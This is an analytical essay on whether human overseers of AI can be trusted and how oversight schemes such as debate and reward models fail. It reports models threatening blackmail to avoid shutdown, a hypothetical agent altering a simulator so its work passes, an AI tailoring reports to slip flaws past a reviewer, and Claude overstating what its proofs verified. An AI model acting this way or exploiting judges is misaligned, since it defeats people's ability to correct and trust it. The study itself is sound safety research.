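Byrnes wrote up his back-and-forth on the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notices that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody could detect, so nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes minds lying even when the other person wouldn't be upset to find out, and that he hardly minds annoying people by saying something he is confident is true. That looks more like pride than fear. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew,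 who led Singapore for three decades and supposedly stayed sane and humble. He isn't a great example, since his government held political opponents for years without trial. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of set-up.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Berg's 2021 post, doubted that decency would survive a large increase in intelligence. People's cognitive limits may help shape how their morals develop, so a design that is trustworthy at human level might not be trustworthy with ten times the resources. Byrnes replied that exceptionally inventive people don't seem to have worse motives than anyone else. But even the best inventors differ from other people far less than a superintelligence would, so his examples don't settle whether decency would survive such an increase.

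Most of this exchange is about AI systems with human-like motives. A human overseer who controls the decisions of a very capable AI may gain power over other people while losing power relative to the AI. Power over other people can corrupt the overseer, and weakness relative to the AI exposes the overseer to bribes and threats.

### Interests, norms and sanctions

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argues that we trust people when we think they have an interest in taking our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He calls this "encapsulated interest". A mechanic who wants your custom for the next twenty years has a reason to fix your brakes properly, whether or not she likes you. On this view, too, Kant's neighbours relied on Kant rather than trusted him, because he didn't take his walks for their sake.

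A problem with this view is that anyone who can change an overseer's interests can change how trustworthy she is. Suppose her post is worth $500,000 more to her than the next best job, and she would lose it if she were caught taking a bribe. If the chance of getting caught is 30%, taking a bribe has an expected cost of $150,000, so an offer of $100,000 isn't worth accepting. An AI system could make a bribe worth accepting by offering $200,000, or by helping her hide the payment. If its help reduced the chance of getting caught to 10%, the expected cost would fall to $50,000, and the $100,000 offer would be worth accepting.

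Threats work by making people worse off if they refuse. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, several AI models threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down.

An overseer's interests can also shift without bribes or threats. She may work with the AI every day and rarely meet the public. If the system makes her job easier and her results look good, she gains an interest in keeping it running.

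Hardin's account suggests that an employer could rotate overseers, keep their identities from the AI, or require approval from two people who don't know each other. These measures protect the overseer's motives, but they don't help her judge a plan she can't understand.

Other accounts explain trustworthiness by social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Such a norm can keep an overseer honest even when she would gain from taking a bribe. But an AI could try to change her expectations instead of appealing to her interests, for example by telling her that reviewers on the other shifts always pass plans like this one. If she learns about her colleagues mainly through the AI, she has no easy way to check this.

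Reputation can keep people honest even when they work far away. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that it did so for the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who entrusted their goods to agents in distant ports. In his account, the agents stayed honest because the whole group would refuse to hire anyone who had cheated one member. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this and attribute more of the agents' honesty to courts. Both explanations require someone to discover the cheating. Where nobody can tell whether an overseer's decision was right, sanctions can only punish decisions that look wrong, so a sensible overseer will learn to make the decisions that are easiest to defend.

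### When one reasoner can justifiably trust another

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, treats trust as a mathematical problem. On his MATS mentor page, *Abram Demski*, he asks when one reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other AI progress. He mainly wants to know when people can trust AI, the reverse of Berg's question, but some of the definitions apply in both directions.

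He models both reasoners with logical induction, a method introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) for handling uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for such uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every logical consequence of what they know. *Logical Induction* treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently makes unlimited profits against those prices while risking only a limited amount.

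Suppose the market priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. About one such digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share per digit would make about 10 cents per share on average, indefinitely. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so the price must settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. But most of their guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be very long, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

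Demski takes his criterion for trust from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), which holds that deferring to someone's opinions means preferring to let them make your decisions. Suppose you think a wet spring and a dry spring are equally likely, and you must bet $1 on one of them at even odds. If you choose, your expected gain is zero. You could instead let a forecaster choose. She gives wet weather a probability of 80% when the spring will be wet, and dry weather 90% when it will be dry. She isn't certain, but she always picks the winning side, so you would gain $1 by letting her choose. If her probabilities always leaned the wrong way, you would lose $1.

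Dorst and colleagues extend this to every possible decision. You totally trust an expert if, for any quantity X and any number t,

E(X, given that the expert expects X to be at least t) ≥ t,

where E stands for your own expectation. If you learn that the forecaster expects at least 50 centimetres of rain, for example, you must then expect at least 50 centimetres too. They prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you would let the expert make any decision for you, assuming that the expert wants what you want. This gives Berg's word "worthy" a precise meaning, but doesn't say what in a person's brain or upbringing would make them worthy.

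Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that delegating every decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment with it. If you learned what the agent believed and wanted, you would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. People seldom want exactly the same things, so few human overseers could meet this standard for anyone but themselves.

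Trust over a limited range of decisions is much easier to justify. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a forecaster is badly underconfident. She gives rain a probability of 60% when it is certain to come and 40% when it is certain not to. You know this about her, but you don't know which forecast she will make, and you think rain is 50% likely. Someone will offer you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't know yet. You should let her decide whether to buy it. If it costs between 40 and 60 cents, she buys it only when rain is coming, and at any other price she does what you would have done. Delegating is right even though you would disagree with her about some bets. If you knew she had said 60%, for example, you would pay 90 cents for the ticket, and she wouldn't.

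Their framework also treats accuracy and values separately, so good will can't stand in for competence, although a surplus of one can sometimes make up for a shortage of the other, as when people hire a financial adviser despite disliking the fees. They add that an agent with more capabilities faces different problems, so its performance on your problems may not predict its performance on the ones it faces. Similarly, an overseer's past record may not predict how well they will judge plans that only an AI could have produced.

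These theorems assume that both parties maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by the laws of probability, which neither people nor current AI systems do reliably. Demski also co-wrote *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which defines trust as not wanting to modify the other agent when one could. By this definition, an AI trusts its overseers if it is content to let them correct it or switch it off. The paper starts with the simpler case of an agent that trusts its own later decisions.

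Demski and colleagues prove two basic results for agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. The first agent plans all its actions in a single calculation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its environment doesn't reward or punish it for how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once has no later decision to trust. The second agent makes its decisions one at a time, but the proof assumes that these decisions already fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to try weaker ones. They describe all of these results as sketches.

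The more ambitious result, about trust between two different logical inductors, isn't yet established. An earlier post, *Seeking Collaborators*, mentions only a limited proof that an agent based on logical induction can trust itself. In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns tried to extend the total-trust criterion to logical inductors, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Demski reports in *What comes with cheap math?* that Claude produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But he hadn't yet read those proofs, or even the exact statements that Lean had checked, and he and Berns had already found several big gaps between what Claude claimed and what it had verified.

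Demski lists ways in which the model falls short even if every proof is sound. It leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction helps to make itself true. It also covers only whether people are training an AI towards the right goal, not whether the AI will adopt that goal. Lean can't check whether a model describes the world well, so Demski was slowly rewriting the results by hand to judge whether they made sense.

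## Proofs about oversight that take human judgement as given

Demski is trying to prove when one reasoner should trust another. Theorists who study debate set that question aside and assume that a person can answer small questions correctly. They work out how large a question two competing AI systems could settle with the person's help. Their proofs model the person as an oracle, a function O that takes a question u, written as a string of zeros and ones, and returns O(u), which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The model leaves out how the person reached the answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement this way.

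### What debate could decide in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the question, n. Computer scientists call growth like n² or n³ polynomial and regard it as manageable, unlike 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class is large because a computer can reuse memory. To count the prime numbers with up to 100 binary digits, it can test the candidates one at a time and remember only the running count. That takes about 10³⁰ tests, but the count never needs more than 100 binary digits.

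In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei prove that for every problem in PSPACE, some judge that is a polynomial-time program can get the right answer from a debate of polynomial length, as long as both sides play optimally. Without help, such a judge can solve only problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence that the judge can check, the judge can handle the class NP. Computer scientists believe that each further reply lets the judge handle harder problems, but nobody has proved that the larger classes contain harder problems.

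The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One AI debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only a few of the possible arguments about Alaska and Bali, but optimal debaters choose their strongest reply each time, so their exchange is evidence of how the other arguments would have gone.

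The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with a program that never errs. It also allows a different judge for each problem, so it doesn't show that one person could judge them all. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the results "analogies only" and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments. They infer that above some level of judging ability, only the AI systems' abilities limit debate, but they weren't sure that people reach that level.

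### A dispute over 1,024 receipts

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total of 1,024 handwritten receipts, and the judge has time only to read one receipt and do a few simple additions. Alice states her total and a separate total for each half of the receipts, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to her figure. If her total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob, who has added up all the receipts, can say which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten halvings a single receipt is left, which the judge reads. Her figure for that receipt will be wrong if she lied about the total, but if she told the truth, it will be right whichever halves Bob chose. A million receipts would need only twenty halvings. *AI safety via debate* uses the same method to settle a dispute about the number of primes.

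Now suppose the judge's attention wanders, so each reading has a 1% chance of being wrong. The verdict depends on one receipt, so it is wrong about 1% of the time. Neither debater can predict or exploit these errors. Reading the last receipt three times and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 0.03%.

Suppose instead that the judge reads 1,014 receipts perfectly but always misreads the other ten, because the clerk who wrote them made 1s that look like 7s. The judge is still right about 99% of the receipts. But one of the ten, receipt 700, is for $100, and Alice knows the judge will read it as $700. She adds $600 to the total and to every subtotal that includes that receipt. All her other figures are true, so an honest Bob has to trace the false subtotals down to receipt 700, where the judge sides with Alice. She wins every time, even if the judge rereads the receipt.

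Alice can also lose by giving the true total, because Bob can lead her to receipt 700, where the judge will conclude that she lied. The only total no opponent can defeat is the one the judge would reach by reading all 1,024 receipts, including any misreadings.

Proofs with a human oracle also define the right answer by human judgement. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) describes the usual model as a branching computation that consults a person at the end of each branch. The whole computation is too large to run, so debate skips most of it and gives the answer that it would have produced. The proofs therefore show that debate can let a judge who is right on the small questions answer vastly larger ones, but they give no reason to expect that the judge will be right on the small ones.

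### Judge hacking

Alice's $600 is an example of judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A debater can do this without planning to, because training reinforces whatever wins. A system that happens to win by inflating receipt 700 will learn to do it again.

A good track record offers little protection, because Alice needs only one receipt that the judge misreads. If the judge misreads ten of the 1,024 receipts, a test on 300 picked at random will almost certainly include at least one of them. If the judge misreads only one, the test has a 71% chance of missing it.

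There is already some empirical evidence of the problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters against an AI judge and came to regard judge hacking as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters.

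Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine errors by the judge in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial that judging is reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could steer towards, and not just for typical claims.

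A jury could help a great deal with the receipts. Suppose five judges each misread ten of the 1,024 receipts, with each judge's ten chosen independently at random. The majority gets a receipt wrong only if at least three judges misread it, and the chance that this happens with even one receipt is about 1%. A question with more receipts needs a larger jury. With a million receipts and the same error rate, a jury of five would get about ten receipts wrong. With eleven judges, the chance of getting even one wrong falls to about 1 in 2,400.

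As with the committee of hydrologists, these figures depend on the jurors making different mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata expect that a bias shared by most jurors would survive a majority vote, even in a bigger jury. They leave open how much weight to give jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether juries should include AI systems as well as people.

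How far a jury helps therefore depends on where the errors come from. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Idiosyncratic priors differ from person to person, so a jury should cancel many of them out. A moral blind spot that a whole society shares would survive in any jury drawn from it. The main concern in *AI safety via debate* is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The paper suggests majority votes among randomly chosen judges, but also giving more weight to better judges, training them, and finding out which kinds of question people can't judge with confidence. If those questions could be identified, the judge could refuse to rule on them, as with the receipts in the bad handwriting.

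### Lies that an honest debater can't find

Bob could follow Alice's lie because he had added up every receipt, and the 2018 theorem allows him unlimited computing power for such work. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a difficulty that can result, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard to check that the opponent knows one is false but can't tell which.

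For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Bob learns from a fast test that it isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. One of her claims about the ranges is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to know which, and no known method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If he guesses at each split, he has one chance in 1,024 of picking the range with the factor all ten times in ten splits.

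Here Bob could show the judge his test instead. On a less tidy subject, he might have only a strong suspicion. The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says her argument hides a flaw, because honest arguments that are hard to check would then lose too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments also appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing them in.

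Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, solves part of the problem. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. However, the honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, whereas in the original scheme the debaters fill in only the branch they are arguing about. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate therefore covers a more limited class of problems.

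In the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a part and argue that his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If she has hidden the flaw so well that even she can't find it, she can't show that his estimates are wrong.

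An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in Bob's probabilities don't change the conclusion. The argument about factors is far from stable. Suppose she divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges, and Bob thinks each range is 99.9% likely to contain no factor. If he treats the ranges as independent, he gets a 36% chance that the number is prime. If he had said 99.99%, he would have got 90%. Bob can't reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, so the guarantee doesn't cover arguments of this form, even about numbers that really are prime. It is also unclear whether the debaters' strategies can run in polynomial time, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

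One way to make an argument stable is to back each part with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote among them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras admit that the independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* claims that this is a serious hole, because a prover could supply evidence that passes every check a judge could run but is correlated enough to destroy the vote's safety margin. Its author doesn't work on debate, and no specialist had checked the argument when the post appeared. Still, the general danger is real enough, since pieces of evidence can share a flaw just as experts can.

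### How much work the judge has to do

People have limited time to judge debates, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict. The debaters can make the transcript as long as they like.

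Their method is cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts it all or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and the two values that went into it. If the computation has s steps, this takes

log₂(s) + 3

bits. A computation of about a million steps needs 23 bits, and one of about a billion needs 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to log n. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which adds to PSPACE a fixed hint for each length of question.)

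The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) of them, which is ten for an input of 1,024 bits. It may be very hard to find out whether some problems need more. A proof that a problem solvable in polynomial time requires log₂(n) + 6 bits would also show that it requires a circuit of at least 8n logic gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for any explicit problem is about 5n.

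The debaters in this model are all-powerful, and the judge never misreads a bit. Each bit also matters more when the judge reads only a few, so a judge who reads 23 bits out of a million and misreads one may well give the wrong verdict.

Li and colleagues published the latest protocol in October 2026. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the published studies on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 studies and she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the assumption, a single false one would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The rules therefore let him object that her claim is too sensitive,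 in which case she loses.

The number ρ (rho) measures this sensitivity: Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a lie. For the claim about 66 studies, ρ is 4. If each study is debated in turn, and so on for d levels, his chance of ending on a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 for three levels. Running the debate 300 times would catch Alice with about 99% probability and require 300 human judgements. Checking all 99 items at each of three levels would require about 970,000.

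The protocol handles the same class of problems as the prover-estimator version, with the stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. The prover-estimator version's guarantee against lies held only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Low sensitivity also offers some protection against a faulty judge. If the judge wrongly rejects five of the 66 studies, Alice can concede them and still have 61, well over half. The judge would have to reject 17 sound studies to defeat her. The receipts example had no such margin, because every misreading changed the total. But people's errors tend to be correlated. A judge with an unreasonable dislike of telephone surveys will reject every study that used one, and there could easily be 17 of those.

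In a post, Irving looks for ways to strengthen debate against a limited amount of systematic error. Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone would choose the assumed error rate, ε. A rate measured on everyday questions would be a poor choice because the debaters influence which questions reach the judge.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on protocols that can only query human judgement as a black box. If the best available breakdown of a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs at least on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a false part reliably. They conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box restriction and assuming something about how human judgements are structured. Berg wanted to examine human judgement to find out why people deserve trust, and this result gives theorists a separate reason to examine it. But the structure they need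 might only concern how a person's answers to different questions fit together, which wouldn't explain why the answers are right.

### Telling values from mistakes

Human values can't be checked against a known correct answer, as the amount on a receipt can. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observing people's behaviour, for however long, isn't enough for an AI system to work out what they want and where they go wrong, and so to correct for their mistakes.

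They describe a person using a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, the process that turns wants into actions. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π = p(R). An observer sees only π, and for any R, there is some planner that would produce the same π.

Suppose a rater who compares chatbot answers always picks the longer one. At least four explanations fit:

- The rater wants long answers and is good at choosing them.
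- The rater wants correct answers and mistakes length for a sign of correctness.
- The rater wants short answers and always makes the worst possible choice.
- The rater doesn't want anything in particular and clicks on the longer answer out of habit.

More comparisons wouldn't help, because all four explanations predict every click. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't work either. The perfectly rational rater, the perfectly irrational one and the creature of habit are all about as simple as any explanation that fits. The second explanation is the most believable, but it will probably be more complicated than the others because it has to describe both what the rater wants and how the rater goes wrong.

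RLHF avoids the problem by assuming that raters make only random mistakes, so this rater would teach a chatbot to pad its answers. If the second explanation is true, the chatbot should give correct answers, even when they are short and the rater votes against them. A debate about which answer the rater would really want doesn't settle the matter if the same rater answers its last question.

Asking the rater doesn't settle the question either, because the rater's answer is also behaviour. Suppose someone shows the rater that many of the long answers were wrong, and the rater says they regret choosing them. Most people would take this as good evidence for the second explanation. This assumes that the rater is sincere, and that regret is a better guide to what someone wants than a quick click. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither follows from the behaviour.

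*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment has no well-defined target, partly because behavioural evidence is incomplete. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that values can't be learned from behaviour without other assumptions. People make such assumptions about each other every day, mostly with success. But developers who want an AI system to correct its raters' mistakes have to decide which assumptions to build in, and they will probably judge the results by whether they look right to people.

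## How stronger prediction and optimisation affect a human judge

When an answer looks right to people, whether it is right depends partly on the system that produced it. Prediction and optimisation cause different problems for a human judge, though the commenter who was pessimistic about human oversight mentioned them together as AI's "prediction/optimization power".

### Judging moves that nobody can foresee

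Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. They couldn't predict its exact moves, since anyone who could would be able to play equally well by making the same moves. But they could predict that it would beat almost anybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a superhuman intelligence and was told in a rejection letter that nobody could.

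*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, helps explain this confidence with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed.

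A person can predict a program's result from its aim and skill without understanding its moves. Similarly, overseers can often judge a result without understanding how the AI produced it. For example, a shop owner who can't read code can see whether a new website takes orders.

An overseer can use a system's skill to predict the outcome only if they know what the system is aiming at. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. If they hadn't known whether it was trying to win or to make the game last as long as possible, they could have inferred much less from its skill about who would win. A surprising move by a very capable AI system is good news if the system shares the overseer's goal, but may be bad news if it doesn't.

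Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from the consequences of its past actions. That may not help here, because a system that aims at good work and one that aims at approval will behave alike wherever the judge can tell good work from bad. They will behave differently only where the judge makes mistakes, and the judge won't notice the difference there.

The overseer also has to see the outcome, preferably in time to prevent serious harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing.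 An engineer who predicted fewer outages would be right for months or years, until the grid suffered a catastrophic blackout.

### When the AI predicts the judge

Suppose the AI is better at prediction than the human judge, and it uses this ability to predict her decisions. It earns reward when she approves its report, and the report has a serious flaw. There are 20 ways to write the report, each with an independent 5% chance that she would miss the flaw. If the AI can't predict her, it picks a version at random and gets the report past her 5% of the time. If it predicts her perfectly, it succeeds whenever at least one of the 20 versions would work, which is 64% of the time. With 100 versions, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

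The reviewer reads one report in every case, and her error rate on randomly chosen versions would still be 5%. This is a form of judge hacking in which the trial and error happens in advance, where she can't see it.

A human judge can't out-think a system that predicts her better than she predicts it, but she can choose what to check at random. Suppose she has time to read 10 files out of 100, one of which is bad. If she picks files by instinct and the system has learned to predict her picks, it can hide the bad file among those she won't read. If she picks at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it, and a system that hides one bad file in each of 20 audits has only a 12% chance of never being caught. Randomness can protect her choice of what to read, but she can't use it to protect her verdict, because that has to depend on what the file contains.

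Good prediction can also help a judge. A system that can predict which of her decisions she would later regret could warn her before she makes them. Even a reward model, which predicts approval, does no harm until something searches for answers that score highly on it.

### What selection does to a judge's errors

The effect of that search is easiest to see in a small model. Let the approval that an answer gets be

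S = V + E,

where V is the answer's true value and E is the judge's error. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's errors then vary as much as the answers do, so this is a poor judge. An AI system writes N answers and submits the one the judge likes best.

With ten answers, the winner's approval is 2.18 on average. Its expected true value is 1.09, and the judge overestimates it by another 1.09. With 1,000 answers, the true value rises to 2.29 and so does the overestimate. The split is even because V and E have equal variances. In general the share of the approval that reflects true value is

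Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normal errors. The judge is always too pleased with the winner, but choosing from more answers still helps. An infallible judge would get 1.54 from ten answers and 3.24 from 1,000, so even this poor judge gets 71% of the possible benefit.

With a rare flaw added, one answer in 1,000 is worthless on average (an expected V of 0) but certain to win the judge's approval.

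| Answers in the pool | Chance that at least one is certain to win | Expected true value without the flaw | Expected true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | about 0 |

The flaw hardly matters while the pool of answers is small. The expected value peaks at about 1.6, with a pool of between 100 and 200 answers, and then falls until the search gives no benefit. The judge doesn't notice the decline because the winning answers look as good as ever. A test on 300 random answers would probably miss the flaw, as with a single misread receipt.

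### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated this in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Whether Goodhart's law causes serious harm depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large, the judge's approval remained a useful target even with 10,000 answers.

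Suppose an answer gets an approval of 8, which is extremely high. It might be an excellent answer that the judge overrates (V = 4, E = 4) or an average one that the judge overrates by twice as much (V = 0, E = 8). If errors are normally distributed, the excellent answer is about nine million times as likely, because very large errors are so rare. If errors instead follow a power law in which doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer, the average answer is about 370 times as likely, so a search for extremely high approval will tend to find badly overrated average answers rather than excellent ones.

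El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of selecting harder on an imperfect measure depends on how its errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure and the goal stay positively correlated among the top-scoring options, though the correlation slowly shrinks towards zero. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, so that further selection does harm. For such cases, they suggest as a rule of thumb that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the options. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

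Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the error in a judge's approval has a heavy enough tail, approval can grow without limit while the answers end up no better than the untrained model's. This can happen even with the penalty developers usually apply to keep a model close to its original behaviour. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value can keep rising too. Independence probably doesn't hold in practice, but Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dropping this assumption doesn't change the nature of the effect as long as both the goal and the error have light tails.

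Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models, whose scores seemed to be light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those models but provides little evidence about people, since someone who responds sensibly to ordinary letters may still send their savings to a skilled con artist.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among the best answers governs the result of training. Those answers make up a small part of any ordinary test, so a judge's average accuracy is the wrong number to look at.

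### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a large reward model, which they called the gold model, stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected or trained answers to please the smaller models, and watched what happened to the gold score R. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For picking the best of n answers, they found

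R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. In the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes when choosing from about 150 answers, and the gain has gone by about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

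Normally distributed errors alone can't explain the fall, because with them the true value would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

One of their results counts against the idea that a more capable AI must exploit its judge sooner. A model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. But they tried only two sizes, neither capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warn that the formulas may break down for systems that are. The experiment also leaves out the gold model's own mistakes, so it doesn't cover cases like a human rater preferring an answer that only appears right.

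Later work has asked how much more human feedback would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising their number to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. The data for their smallest reward models fit log M about as well as its square root, and in that case a million would do. Either way, returns to extra feedback diminish steeply. They haven't yet tested the law on human preferences.

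The same pattern appears when an AI judge grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a rise and decay like Gao's on tasks unlike those in training. In *MetaRubric* (2026), a model trained on health questions earned more and more reward while a panel of three stronger AI judges found that it satisfied the rubric less. The weaker judge that assigned the reward had been giving credit for information that wasn't in the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics it studied went to things an answer should contain. Training raised satisfaction of those criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of criteria about correctness or things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

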